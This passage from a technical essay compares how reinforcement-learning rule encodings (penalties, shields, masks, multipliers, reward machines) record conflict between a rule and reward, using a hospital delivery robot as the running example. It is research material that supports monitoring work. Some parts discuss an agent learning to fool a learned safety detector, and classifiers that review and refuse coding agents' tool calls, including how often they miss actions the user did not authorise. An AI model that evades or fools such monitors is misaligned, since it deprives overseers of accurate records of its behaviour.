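The 2026 version extends the method to neural-network policies and continuous environments. Parac and colleagues report that it performs about as well as handcrafted reward machines and better than a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember. Both versions assume that the agent knows for certain how each episode ended, for example because a person checks. The algorithm compares these outcomes with its beliefs to decide when to learn a new machine. A compliance log usually has no such check, because engineers keep the log to find out whether the robot complied. A hospital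 could provide a partial check by comparing the log with the nurses' records for a sample of days.

### After the first breach

Once the robot's automaton reaches *breached*, it stays there. The failure states in Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' reward machines also have no outgoing transitions. This makes sense for a task that ends when the agent fails, but a hospital robot keeps working. If it breaks the reporting rule on the first of 1,000 deliveries, the log is the same whether it complies on the other 999 or never reports again.

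The designer can instead count each breach and return the automaton to *clear*. Given the sequence *enter, deliver, enter, deliver, enter, report, deliver*, the original automaton enters *breached* at the second event and records nothing afterwards. The resetting version records two breaches and one repaired entry, but it gives no credit for a late report. If the hospital considers a late report better than none, the automaton needs another state for robots that have missed the deadline but still have to report.

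Allowing the automaton to leave a violated state creates a different risk, because someone who looks only at the final state can miss an earlier violation. Tomic and colleagues suggest a definition of violation for norms that require one action before another. Under it, if Robby pays and then picks up the batteries, he violates the norm. If he then pays again, the norm's status becomes neutral, because one payment came before the pickup and the other after it.

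An absorbing breach state can also change behaviour when it affects the reward. If the robot is penalised for moving to *breached*, only its first breach is penalised. Robby faced a similar situation in the version where rewards for individual norms stopped after a violation. What an agent does after its first breach is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it had not yet breached the rule. Engineers who want to know how often the agent breaks the rule could start a new episode after each breach, or use the resetting automaton in training as well.

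### Duties without a deadline

Suppose the hospital drops the words "before its next delivery" and only requires the robot to report each entry at some point. A robot that never reports an entry would stay in *report owed* forever. But a robot that will report later could produce the same log, however long, so no finite log can prove a breach.

RML's verdict for this situation is *Currently False*, which means that the events so far don't satisfy the rule but some continuation would. The verdict is *False* only if no continuation could satisfy the rule, which never happens with a duty that has no deadline.

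The original deadline works only if the robot makes another delivery, so a robot that enters the ward and then stops working never breaks the reporting rule. A time limit fixes this. For a limit of 50 steps, the designer can add a countdown of 50 states or use a counter in RML.

If the hospital doesn't want a time limit, engineers can log how long each report has been outstanding. If the robot's last 200 reports all arrived within 10 steps and the current one is 500 steps late, something has probably gone wrong, even though the robot hasn't broken the rule yet.

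Most runs also end before every duty is settled. Robby's episodes lasted at most 2,000 steps, and he received the main reward only if every norm was fulfilled, so he lost it if a norm was still neutral at the end, just as he did if one was violated. This rule is reasonable for training a robot to finish its task, but a compliance log that used it would treat a robot whose run ended two steps before its report the same as one that had delivered without reporting. Counting outstanding reports separately from repaired entries and breaches would be more accurate.

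## Which encodings leave a record of conflict, and which leave none?

A shield, a multiplier and an automaton all keep the rule at least partly separate from the reward, so each gives engineers something to log. The simplest encoding subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent breaks the rule, and it leaves the least evidence of conflict.

### A fixed penalty

Suppose the hospital subtracts 2 from the delivery robot's reward for each trip through the ward. The ward route then earns 8 and the detour earns 7, so the robot learns to take the ward route on every trip. With a penalty of 4, the ward route earns 6 and the robot never takes it. In both cases, taking the detour gives up 3 of the original reward, but neither run produces that number. The robot would behave the same way with any penalty below 3, and the same way with a penalty of 100 as with 4.

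*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues against fixed penalties for strict requirements, points out that a fixed penalty is a Lagrange multiplier with a step size of zero. The penalty stays at the value the designer chose, so it contains no information about the environment.

Engineers can estimate the smallest penalty that makes the robot take the detour by training it several times with different penalties. If they know that this value lies between 0 and 10, they can start with a penalty of 5, see that the robot takes the detour, and try 2.5 next. Five runs, with penalties of 5, 2.5, 3.75, 3.125 and 2.8125, would place the value between 2.81 and 3.13. But each penalty requires a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues describe a similar search for the penalty that would make a neural network set half of its parameters to zero. The search took seven runs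 to get within one percentage point of the target, while a constrained method can do it in one.

The search can also give the wrong number. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' examples, a system picks a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimise a loss of $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.6, the best permitted choice has a loss of 0.8, and loosening the limit slightly would lower the loss at a rate of $0.6/0.8=0.75$. No fixed penalty on $\sin x$ leads to this choice, because the system picks $x=\pi/2$ if the penalty is below 1 and $x=0$ if it is above 1. Engineers who searched for the switching point would find 1, a third more than the true rate of 0.75.

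A system that can randomise avoids this problem. If it chose the costly end 60% of the time and the other end 40%, its average cost would be 0.6, its average loss would be only 0.4, and the price really would be 1. The gap therefore matters mainly for policies that always choose the same action in the same situation.

Fixed penalties and multipliers also respond differently when following a rule means giving up more reward. In the earlier example with a 10% limit, the detour's reward fell from 7 to 4, the optimal multiplier doubled, and the robot still used the ward on 10% of trips. With a fixed penalty of 4, the ward route would now earn 6 and the detour 4, so a retrained robot would go from never entering the ward to always entering it. With a penalty of 100, it would keep taking the detour, and nobody would notice that following the rule now meant giving up more reward.

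Ramirez and colleagues are also concerned about accountability. A constraint specifies the level a system has to meet, so anyone can check whether it does, and relaxing the requirement means visibly changing that level. A penalty specifies no such level, so an engineer who lowers the robot's penalty from 4 to 2 appears to be doing routine tuning, even though the robot will then go through the ward on every trip. To get the same result with a constraint, the engineer would have to raise the limit to 100% of trips, which the hospital would probably question.

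Penalties can suit soft preferences, and a system may satisfy a constraint on its training data but break it on new data. Still, a stated limit gives engineers a standard for checking the system's behavior on new data.

### Reward and penalty in one number

Much of the missing information is lost when the training code adds the penalty to the reward. If the log shows a reward of 6 for a trip, the robot may have earned 10 and lost 4 to a penalty, or it may have earned 6 without breaking any rule. Donnelly and colleagues similarly complain that reward functions usually return a number without any information about why the agent received it.

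More elaborate systems can lose information in the same way. Alcaraz describes AJAR, an earlier framework in which a separate component judges whether an agent acted ethically. The framework turns this judgement into a number and combines it with the task reward. A log of the combined number wouldn't show whether a low value came from poor task performance or an unfavourable ethical judgement.

Storing the two parts separately solves this problem and takes little extra work, because the code already computes both before adding them. An entry of 10 for the task and −4 for the rule shows a breach, so the log now records behavioural conflict. It still doesn't record price conflict, because a robot that always takes the detour logs 7 for the task and 0 for the rule on every trip.

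To see the price, engineers need separate value estimates as well, like those of Neufeld's norm-guided agent. In a method called reward decomposition, the agent learns one value function for each part of the reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) notes that these add up to the ordinary one:

$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)+Q_{\text{rule}}(s,a).$$

With a penalty of 4, the robot takes the detour because its total of 7 is higher than the other route's 6. Following the rule lowers the task value the robot gets from 10 to 7. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also argues for showing people the separate values, since a single total doesn't reveal which factors counted for or against an action.

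The separate estimates needn't make the agent worse at its task. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic, 2022) adds them to the SAC algorithm and reports similar performance. It also proposes a measure of how much each part of the reward influences the agent's decisions. A crude version for the robot is to delete the rule values and check whether its choice changes. With a penalty of 4, the robot switches from the detour to the ward, so the penalty made it obey. With a penalty of 2, it takes the ward either way. If the ward were worth only 5, it would take the detour with or without the rule.

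As with the Q-learning robots, the robot's experience of the ward limits how accurate these estimates can be, and without a shield every exploratory visit actually breaks the rule.

The task values can also fail to show that a rule reduces the robot's return when a breach takes several steps. Suppose the ward route starts with a corridor, and a robot in the corridor can still turn back and earn 6.5. With a penalty of 4, continuing through the ward earns only $10-4=6$, so the robot would turn back, and entering the corridor has a task value of 6.5. This is less than the detour's 7, so the values at the start of the trip suggest that the rule makes no difference to the return. They are calculated for a robot that follows its penalised policy afterwards, but the reduction depends on what the robot could earn without the rule. The values inside the corridor do reveal a conflict, because continuing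 has a task value of 10 there, compared with 6.5 for turning back. A more reliable check would be to train a second agent in simulation without the penalty and compare the two returns.

### Shaping that can't enforce a rule

Some additions to the reward leave no record of conflict because they can't make the agent obey a rule. Designers often add small rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that speeds up learning without changing which policies are best. In this potential-based form, which Parac and colleagues used for a reward machine, a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$.

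The theorem of Ng and colleagues is that every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. The discounted extra rewards of an episode with $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the extra reward changes the return of every policy by the same amount. As Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note, the shaping preserves the order of all policies by return, not just the best one.

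Potential-based shaping therefore can't make an optimal policy obey a rule that conflicts with the original reward. Suppose the hospital gives the ward a potential of −5 and every other place a potential of 0, with $\gamma=0.9$. When the robot enters the ward, it gets an extra reward of −4.5. When it leaves on the next step, it gets 5, which is worth 4.5 when discounted to the time of entry. The two cancel, as they would with a potential of −5,000. The ward route still has the higher return, so a robot that learns well will take it on every trip.

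If the robot does learn to avoid the ward, there may be a mistake in the shaping. Müller and Kudenko stress that the potential has to be zero in the last state of an episode, even if the episode ends only because time ran out. If engineers often cut training episodes short while the robot is in the ward, it receives the −4.5 but never the later reward that would offset it, so the shaping works like an ordinary penalty.

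Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that isn't potential-based, apart from one that rescales the original reward, can make a worse policy look optimal in some environments. Klassen's (2016) lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a row of states leading to a goal, where every move earns a reward of $-1$. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward, a step forward and a step back together earn $2-1=1$, so the agent can collect reward forever without reaching the goal. Enforcing a rule that conflicts with the original reward therefore requires an addition that isn't potential-based, and the designer has to make sure that the agent can't exploit it.

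The theorem is about the best policies, which training may not reach. Müller and Kudenko tested an ideal potential on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. Agents whose value estimates all started at −1 or 1 still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps, while those that started at 0 settled on one quickly. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial estimates are higher by $\Phi$.

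Shaping can therefore change a shield's intervention log completely, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The Q-learning robot behind a perfect shield stopped proposing the ward when its estimates started at 0. If the starting point is given a potential of 20, the shaped reward for the detour is $7-20=-13$, while the estimate for the ward stays at 0 because the robot never goes there. The robot then proposes the ward on every trip, just like the robot whose estimates started at 20, and the intervention rate rises from nearly zero to 100%.

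### The encodings compared

The table assumes that each system logs only what it normally produces. The readings come from the delivery robot example, where the ward route earns 10 and the detour earns 7, except those for the filter inside the policy, which come from the earlier example with a speed limit of 1. The shield rows assume a simple policy-gradient algorithm that stores the proposed action, and the multiplier row assumes a limit of 10% of trips.

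| Encoding | Conflict recorded | When | Robot's reading | Extra logging that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None | Never | Ward on every trip with a penalty of 2, on none with 4 | Task reward and penalty separately, with a value estimate for each |
| Potential-based shaping | None | Never | Ward on every trip | A monitor for ward entries |
| Mask | None | Never | No forbidden proposals | Masked probability (50% throughout) |
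| Shield without penalty | Proposal | Training and operation | Ward proposed on 50% of trips on average | Value of the ward route from a simulator |
| Shield with a penalty of 1 | Proposal, until the agent learns to avoid it | Mainly early training | 50%, falling to 1% after about 1,100 updates | Early logs and policies; value of the ward route from a simulator |
| Filter inside the policy | None | Never | Speed of 1, within the limit | Action before the filter (speed of 1.5, correction of 0.5) |
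| Multiplier | Price | Training | About 3, averaged over the swings | Cost and limit; continued updates in operation |
| Reward machine | Behavioural | Training, and operation if the machine keeps running | *Clear, report owed, breached* after an unreported entry | Machine states separately from rewards |
| Separate monitor | Behavioural | Training and operation | *Clear, report owed, breached* after an unreported entry | A restarted copy that follows proposals |

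Three of the rows with no record would have one after a small change to the code. A mask and a filter inside the policy both compute the policy's original choice and then overwrite it, so engineers can save it first. The separate parts of a penalised reward are just as easy to save. But as earlier sections showed, action aliasing and missing gradients can make a saved choice a poor guide to what the agent would gain by breaking the rule.

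The "when" column matters because many systems stop computing rewards once training ends. A fixed penalty then has no effect, and an ordinary multiplier stops changing. Shields, masks and monitors have to keep running to work, and so does a reward machine if the policy takes its state as an input. In Donnelly and colleagues' system, a separate component turns the reward machine's state and the monitor's verdict into a reward, which makes it easy to log each one separately.

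Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show how to keep updating a multiplier in operation. They train a policy that takes the multiplier as an input and learns what to do at each value. After training, the policy stays fixed, but the system still raises the multiplier when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit. They prove that, if the agent can comply with some margin, it meets the limit in the long run and its average reward is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the best possible. Here $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ is the largest possible difference between the constraint value of a step and the limit. With a step size of 0.1 and a limit of 10%, the robot's $B$ is 0.9, so its average reward would be at most about 0.04 per trip below the best possible.

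This gives engineers a live reading, but the multiplier doesn't always track how much reward the robot gives up by obeying the rule. The robot learned in training to switch to the detour when the multiplier passes 3. If roadworks later reduce the detour's reward to 4, obeying the rule gives up 6 units of reward instead of 3, but the fixed policy still switches at 3, so the multiplier stays near 3 and engineers would not see the change. If builders close the detour entirely, the robot can no longer comply and the multiplier rises without limit, so engineers would see that the rule has become impossible to obey.

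### Training on the signal or monitoring with it

Designers can train the agent to avoid interventions as well as logging them. This often makes the agent safer without the filter, as it did for Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' quadrotor. When Wagener and colleagues raised the penalty for interventions, their trained half-cheetahs were safer without the filter and learned to be safe sooner, but earned less reward. With the simpler filters, only fairly large penalties taught the agents to be safe.

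The drawback is that the log can no longer be used to tell whether the rule lowers the robot's reward. The robot with a penalty of 1 stops proposing the ward, although the rule still reduces its reward by 3 units per trip. An engineer who saw only the final log might conclude that the rule and the reward had never conflicted.

A penalty on interventions can only remove information that the log would otherwise contain. The log of the robot with an unpenalised shield didn't depend on what the ward paid, so a penalty removes no information about the price. The log of the Q-learning robot with the leaky shield did depend on the price, and training that robot to avoid interventions could erase this information.

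Even without an explicit penalty, training can remove the signal if the shield replaces a forbidden action with a poor one. The robot's proposals had no effect on its reward because the shield replaced the ward with the best permitted route. If the shield instead sent the robot back to its base, with a reward of 0, each ward proposal would earn 7 units less than that route, and the robot would stop proposing the ward.

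Two recent methods rely on this effect. *FAITH* (2026), whose experiments include humanoid robots, adds no safety term to the task reward, so that task and safety goals don't compete in policy updates. The policy still adapts to interventions because it trains with the filter in place. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* learn to avoid overrides in the same way. Their filter searches for a safe action close to the policy's proposed action and hands control to a fallback policy if it finds none. In both methods, the intervention rate can fall during training without any penalty for interventions.

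The main argument for leaving safety out of the reward is the convergence proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, which holds even if the policy trains without knowledge of the filter. But the proof does not guarantee safety if the filter fails, as the removal experiments showed. Langlois and Everitt warn against letting a policy rely on a supervisor that will be absent after training, such as one that keeps a self-driving car on the road.

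A more serious risk of training on the signal is that the agent may learn to fool the detector. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a neural network learned to block dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated it. The number of blocked actions would then fall, just as it would if the agent had become safer. A shield that computes safe actions from an accurate model should be much harder to fool than a learned one.

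A learned filter can also weaken as the policy improves, because the policy enters fewer dangerous situations and the filter gets less recent experience of them. *FAITH* keeps old unsafe and borderline experiences in memory to prevent the filter from forgetting them. Without such a safeguard, a falling intervention rate could mean either that the policy had improved or that the filter had become worse at recognising danger.

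Designers can keep part of the record while training on it if they use the second critic that Markgraf and colleagues proposed and log its predictions alongside the task values. For the robot with a shield penalty of 1, both proposals would have a task value of 7, and the ward would also have a predicted penalty of 1. These numbers show that the penalty alone taught the robot to avoid the ward. They don't show how much task reward the robot gives up by avoiding it, because the shield made the task values equal. That amount could be measured in a simulator without the shield.

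If a robot will always have a reliable shield, it seems reasonable to leave interventions out of the reward and use them for monitoring. If the shield might fail or be removed, the robot's safety without it probably matters more than an informative log, and engineers should look for evidence of conflict elsewhere. They could save policies and logs from before the penalty for interventions took effect, or run a monitor whose output is never used in training.

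A signal kept out of the reward can still be biased if engineers use it to choose between policies. Suppose they test ten policies for 100 episodes each and deploy the one with the fewest interventions. If all ten have a true intervention rate of 4% per episode, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will show a rate of 1% or less. The deployed policy's true rate would then be at least four times the rate in its log. Fresh episodes would give an unbiased estimate.

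## How can the signals be read together, and how would one test whether they work?

A strict shield raises the intervention rate without raising the multiplier, and a faulty sensor can make an automaton log many breaches while the shield does not intervene. Engineers who log the signals together can therefore rule out explanations that they could not rule out from any one signal, provided that every entry records its step, policy and rule version.

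### What a log entry needs

Suppose the hospital uses all three methods on its delivery robot. During training, a multiplier limits ward entries to 10% of trips. A monitor automaton tracks whether the robot owes a report, and a shield blocks any delivery until the robot has reported. The robot has just gone through the ward and now proposes to deliver its parcel. The log entry for this step could look like this.

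| Field | Entry | Available after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Deliver | Yes |
| Executed action | Report | Yes |
| Reason for the change | Shield: report owed | Yes |
| Masked probability, or its equivalent for a shield | 0.30 | Yes, if the code still computes it |
| Cost so far | 1 ward entry on this trip | Only if the cost function keeps running |
| Current multiplier | 2.4 | No, unless the system keeps updating it |
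| Automaton state before and after | *Report owed, clear* | Yes, while the monitor runs |
| Policy version | 118 | Yes |
| Rule and shield version | 3 | Yes |

The reason given in a log entry should name both the rule and the component that changed the action, because an additional check or a backup controller can also change it. During training, the entry should also mark any action that the learning algorithm proposed at random.

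A mask leaves the "proposed action" field empty. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats a mask as interfering whenever the agent would have taken a forbidden action without it. If the policy samples its actions, the code can draw one extra action from the unmasked probabilities and log it without executing it, so masks and shields can fill the same log fields.

The log should store the multiplier's input as well as its value. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes two agents with multipliers. One multiplier responds to failures in episodes that have just finished, and the other responds to a network's prediction of how often the current policy would fail without exploration. Two agents with the same recorded failures could therefore have different multipliers.

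Version numbers help explain sudden changes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that learn a model of the environment during training, and marks every shield update on its training curves. In one case, the reward dropped at the first update, after about 1,000 episodes, and recovered as the policy adapted to the new shield. Without the mark, an engineer might have looked for the cause in the policy.

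### Many interventions and a low multiplier

This combination can mean that the policy keeps proposing forbidden actions even though following the rule doesn't reduce its reward, as with the robot whose two routes both earned 7. But the shield may also be keeping the multiplier low. A shield that blocks every ward entry keeps the constraint cost at zero, so the multiplier does not rise, however much reward the policy could earn by entering the ward. To check for a price conflict, engineers can continue training a copy of the policy in a simulator with the shield off and the multiplier on. If the multiplier settles well above zero, following the rule reduces the policy's reward.

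The shield may also be too strict. To check this, engineers can save the simulator's state at each intervention, let the policy continue from there without the shield, and count how many of these runs end in a breach. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), a paper on filtering text from language models, calls an intervention unnecessary if the unfiltered run would have ended safely.

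Even an accurate filter makes unnecessary interventions. Suppose a filter calculates the exact probability that the unfiltered run will end in a breach, and intervenes as soon as this probability exceeds 1%. Up to 99% of its first interventions will be unnecessary, because those runs would have ended safely anyway. With a threshold of 50%, at most half will be unnecessary. Engineers should therefore compare the share of unnecessary interventions with the threshold. If the threshold is 1% and only one intervention in 1,000 prevents a breach, the filter is overestimating the risk.

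*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports collision and override rates for five policies that steer an agent past obstacles to a target. The policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% without a shield, but the shield overrode 5.3% to 11.0% of their actions. The shield may have been strict, or the agents may have kept steering towards the same obstacle after each override. Counting only the first override in each encounter with an obstacle would help distinguish these explanations.

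Another test is to apply the same shield to a policy that engineers already know is safe. If the shield often overrides that policy, it will also override a learner that behaves just as well. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) deliberately creates this problem in a simulated moon landing, using intervention rules based on vertical speed that overlap fully, partly or not at all with the behaviour of an expert policy.

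*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) claims that a policy at the optimum of its constrained training never triggers the shield. This can hold only if the constraint covers every action, so frequent interventions don't always prove that training is unfinished. If the constraint only limits an average, the best policy for the delivery robot enters the ward on 10% of trips, and a shield that bans the ward would override it on all of those trips.

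### Few interventions and a high multiplier

The multiplier may be high because the robot has learned to obey a rule that reduces its reward, which is price conflict without much proposal conflict. It may also be high because it lags behind the policy. Stooke and colleagues found that with the ordinary update, the multiplier trails the constraint cost by a quarter of a cycle, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. Averaging over full cycles removes most of this effect.

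Engineers can check the multiplier more directly by loosening the limit and training again. If a multiplier of 3 is accurate, raising the limit on ward entries from 10% to 12% of trips should raise the average reward by $3\times0.02=0.06$ per trip. The reward on individual trips has a standard deviation of nearly 1, so engineers would need about 2,000 test trips under each limit to make the standard error half as large as the expected gain. If they raise the limit to 30%, the expected gain is 0.6, and about 30 trips under each limit are enough. But if some trips are more urgent than others, the multiplier changes as the limit rises, so a large change measures its average over that range rather than its value at the current limit.

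If the reward doesn't rise, the multiplier was probably too high, or the policy hasn't yet learned to use its new freedom. Engineers can tell which by checking whether the robot now enters the ward more often.

### Both low, with automaton breaches

If the shield and the cost function cover only ward entries, a robot can break the reporting rule repeatedly without affecting the shield interventions or the Lagrange multiplier. Only the automaton tracks the reporting rule in that case, and the breaches it logs may be real. The easiest check is to compare the version fields, since the automaton may be using a newer version of the rule than the shield.

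The next step is to check the labels for a random sample of trips, with and without breaches, against camera recordings or the nurses' records. In a simulator, engineers can run a second copy of the automaton on the true events and compare the two logs.

Even when the labels are correct, the robot may not have chosen to break the rule. In *NormGym* (2026), a simulated grid where agents face hidden norms, agents can push one another into different cells. The environment never counts a move as a violation if something else displaced the agent. A hospital log that only tracks positions would record a ward entry if someone pushed the robot through the door. Comparing the robot's movement with its executed action would reveal the push.

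If the robot did choose the action, its policy may have lacked the information that a report was due. Engineers can test this by retraining the policy with the automaton's state as an input. If the breaches stop, missing information was the likely cause. If they continue, engineers can vary the reward the robot loses by reporting and check whether the number of breaches rises and falls with it.

### A sudden rise after deployment

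The policy may have nothing to do with a rise in interventions. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, trained five policies to drive a simulated vehicle past ten round obstacles to a goal. They then changed the vehicle's mass, braking force or accelerating force. Their shield tries to keep the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance,

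$$\frac{m v^2}{2F_b},$$

where $m$ is the mass, $v$ the speed towards the obstacle and $F_b$ the maximum braking force. In training, the mass was 1 and the braking force was 2, so a vehicle approaching at a speed of 1 needed a distance of 0.25 to stop. If the braking force falls to 0.5, it needs a distance of 1, but an outdated shield still assumes that 0.25 is enough.

With outdated shields, collisions occurred mainly at low braking forces and high masses. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions, but it then intervened more often at low braking forces, even though the policies had not changed. The intervention rate can therefore rise because the shield was corrected, or stay steady because an outdated shield was left in place. Engineers should measure the real braking force and mass and compare them with the values the shield assumes.

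Stolz and colleagues interpret a high intervention rate as misalignment between the shield and the agent. However, a lower mass or a stronger accelerating force raised the rate even though the policies earned similar or better rewards and reached the goal about as often or more. They conclude that a combination of task-specific measures is a better way to judge the agent.

If the per-step intervention rate rises from 1% to 6%, engineers can narrow down the cause by feeding a sample of states from before the rise to the current policy and shield. If the rate on these states is about 1%, the robot is now encountering different situations. If it is about 6%, either the policy or the shield has changed, and replacing each in turn with its previous version will show which.

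The new situations may come from the environment or from the shield's own corrections. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), which studies robot controllers that act on images and language instructions, explains that interventions can change which states a policy visits. One override may put the robot in an unfamiliar position, where it proposes several more forbidden actions. This is a likely explanation if the share of trips with at least one intervention is unchanged and only the number of interventions after the first has grown. If the environment has changed, engineers can add the new situations to the simulator and use a multiplier there to find out whether obeying the rule now reduces reward more than it did before.

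### How much a log with no interventions can prove

If every episode has an independent probability $p$ of an intervention, the probability of seeing none in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 episodes without an intervention, the limit is about 0.3%. At that rate, a robot that makes 200 trips a day would trigger the shield about four times a week. A single intervention in the 1,000 episodes would raise the limit to about 0.47%, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 episodes without an intervention. If the 1,000 episodes contain neither interventions nor breaches, the argument behind Wagener and colleagues' bound implies that, without its shield, the policy would break the rule in at most 0.3% of episodes.

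Episodes are often not independent. Suppose the 1,000 trips come from 20 simulated floor plans with 50 trips on each, and the floor plan alone determines whether the robot makes a forbidden proposal. Repeating a trip on the same plan then adds no information, so the log contains only 20 independent observations and the upper limit is about 14%.

When the trips on a floor plan are only partly alike, a common approximation divides the number of episodes by

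$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of episodes in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between two episodes in the same group. With $m=50$ and $\rho=0.1$, the divisor is 5.9. The 1,000 trips are then worth about 170 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 1.8%. Unfortunately, engineers can't estimate $\rho$ from a log that contains no interventions. They can take it from an earlier, worse policy, or avoid the problem by using 1,000 different floor plans with one trip on each.

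### Checking the policy without a log

Formal verification examines the policy's neural network directly instead of counting events as it runs. The designer specifies a set of inputs, such as every situation with an obstacle close on the left, and an output that would break the rule, such as turning left. A verifier either proves that no input in the set produces this output or returns an input that does.

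Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies and picked the five that performed best. None of the five had a collision in 100 random trials, which is compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 3%. But the verifier found inputs for which each of the five would act unsafely. The researchers analysed hundreds of trained policies this way, and none was safe for every input.

Their method, verification-guided shielding, uses a verifier to decide where a policy needs a shield. A fast algorithm first divides the inputs into regions and tests samples from each one. Marabou, an exact verifier, then checks the regions that look safe, and any region where it finds a counterexample is also treated as unsafe. This left about 60,000 small unsafe regions on average, which the method merges into larger ones. The merged regions can include some safe inputs but never leave out an unsafe one. The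 shield runs only inside these regions, which reduced its use from every step to between 29% and 45% of steps. Exact verification took about two hours per policy. In a second task, robot navigation, the researchers skipped it to save time and relied on a probabilistic guarantee.

The regions show where the policy might make a forbidden proposal, including in situations it has never encountered, but not how often the policy will enter those regions. The policy that needed the shield most, on 44.5% of steps, also had the lowest intervention rate, 5.3%. Verification also ignores reward, so it can't detect price conflict. It needs a rule that can be written as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, and engineers have to repeat the verification whenever the policy changes.

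### Refused tool calls

Corsi and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to verify large language models, so for agents built on them, refusals are a more practical record. When a coding agent tries to run a command or use another tool, a separate model can review the call and refuse it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and were never reviewed, and the reviewer refused 7 of the other 720. The refusal rate was 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. At those rates, if 10 in every 10,000 calls were dangerous,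 only about 8 of the 48 refusals would be correct. The count also depends on who reviews the calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Refusal counts can therefore show how often a reviewer stops an agent, but not how often the agent proposes something dangerous. They also don't show why the agent proposed it, since an honest mistake, an attacker's hidden instruction and a goal of the agent's own can all lead to the same refusal.

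### An experiment with a known conflict

No published study appears to have varied the size of a conflict under each encoding and tested whether the signals change with it. Researchers could do this in a simulation of the delivery task small enough to solve exactly, so that they know before training how much reward the robot loses by following the rule. The detour would always give a reward of 7, and the ward would give 5, 7, 8, 10, 13 or 20. The robot would then lose 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 or 13 units of reward, respectively, on each trip that the rule diverts from the ward.

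The researchers would train 20 policies, each with a different random seed, for every combination of these six values and six encodings: a fixed penalty, a shield, a shield with an intervention penalty, a mask, a multiplier and a reward machine. This requires 720 policies, fewer than the 880 agents that Hamilton and colleagues trained. The same monitor would record ward entries for all of them. The multiplier needs a limit above zero, such as 10% of trips, because its size has no fixed meaning under an outright ban.

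The first test is whether each signal follows the known shadow price. The multiplier, averaged over the later part of training, should be near 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 and 13. With a simple policy-gradient algorithm, the masked probability and the intervention rate of the shield without a penalty should both average about 50%, whatever the ward's reward. If either rose with that reward, the theory that predicts a flat signal would be missing something about how practical algorithms learn.

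The researchers would then freeze every policy, remove all shields and masks, and count violations over 1,000 simulated trips. To test whether a signal predicts these violations, they should compare policies trained with the same ward reward. Otherwise a higher reward could increase both the signal and the violations, and the signal would appear to predict them even if it added no information beyond the reward. Each policy should also count as one observation, however many trips it makes.

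The simulation can also test for false alarms. When the reward for the ward is 5, obeying the rule doesn't reduce the total reward, so the researchers could repeat those runs with a stricter shield, a changed floor plan or a ward sensor that is wrong 1% of the time. They could then ask engineers who don't know which fault is present to identify it from the logs and the checks described above.

Some existing work covers parts of this design. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides environments where the reward agrees with the safety rule and others where the policy with the highest reward is unsafe, but no graded series between them. *NormGym* covers only the end of the scale where breaking a norm never increases the total reward, because it subtracts 20 for each violation and adds 10 for each goal. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks with adjustable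 safety limits, could be a starting point for a larger version.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) compares several safety methods on the same maps. It varies the size of the penalty, the cost limit and the multiplier's step size, but not what the forbidden option offers. On the larger map, at one cost limit, the average return fell from 0.607 to 0 as the multiplier's step size rose from 0.01 to 0.15. Researchers who tested each encoding at a single arbitrary setting could therefore mistake bad tuning for a property of the encoding, so they would need to tune each one separately.

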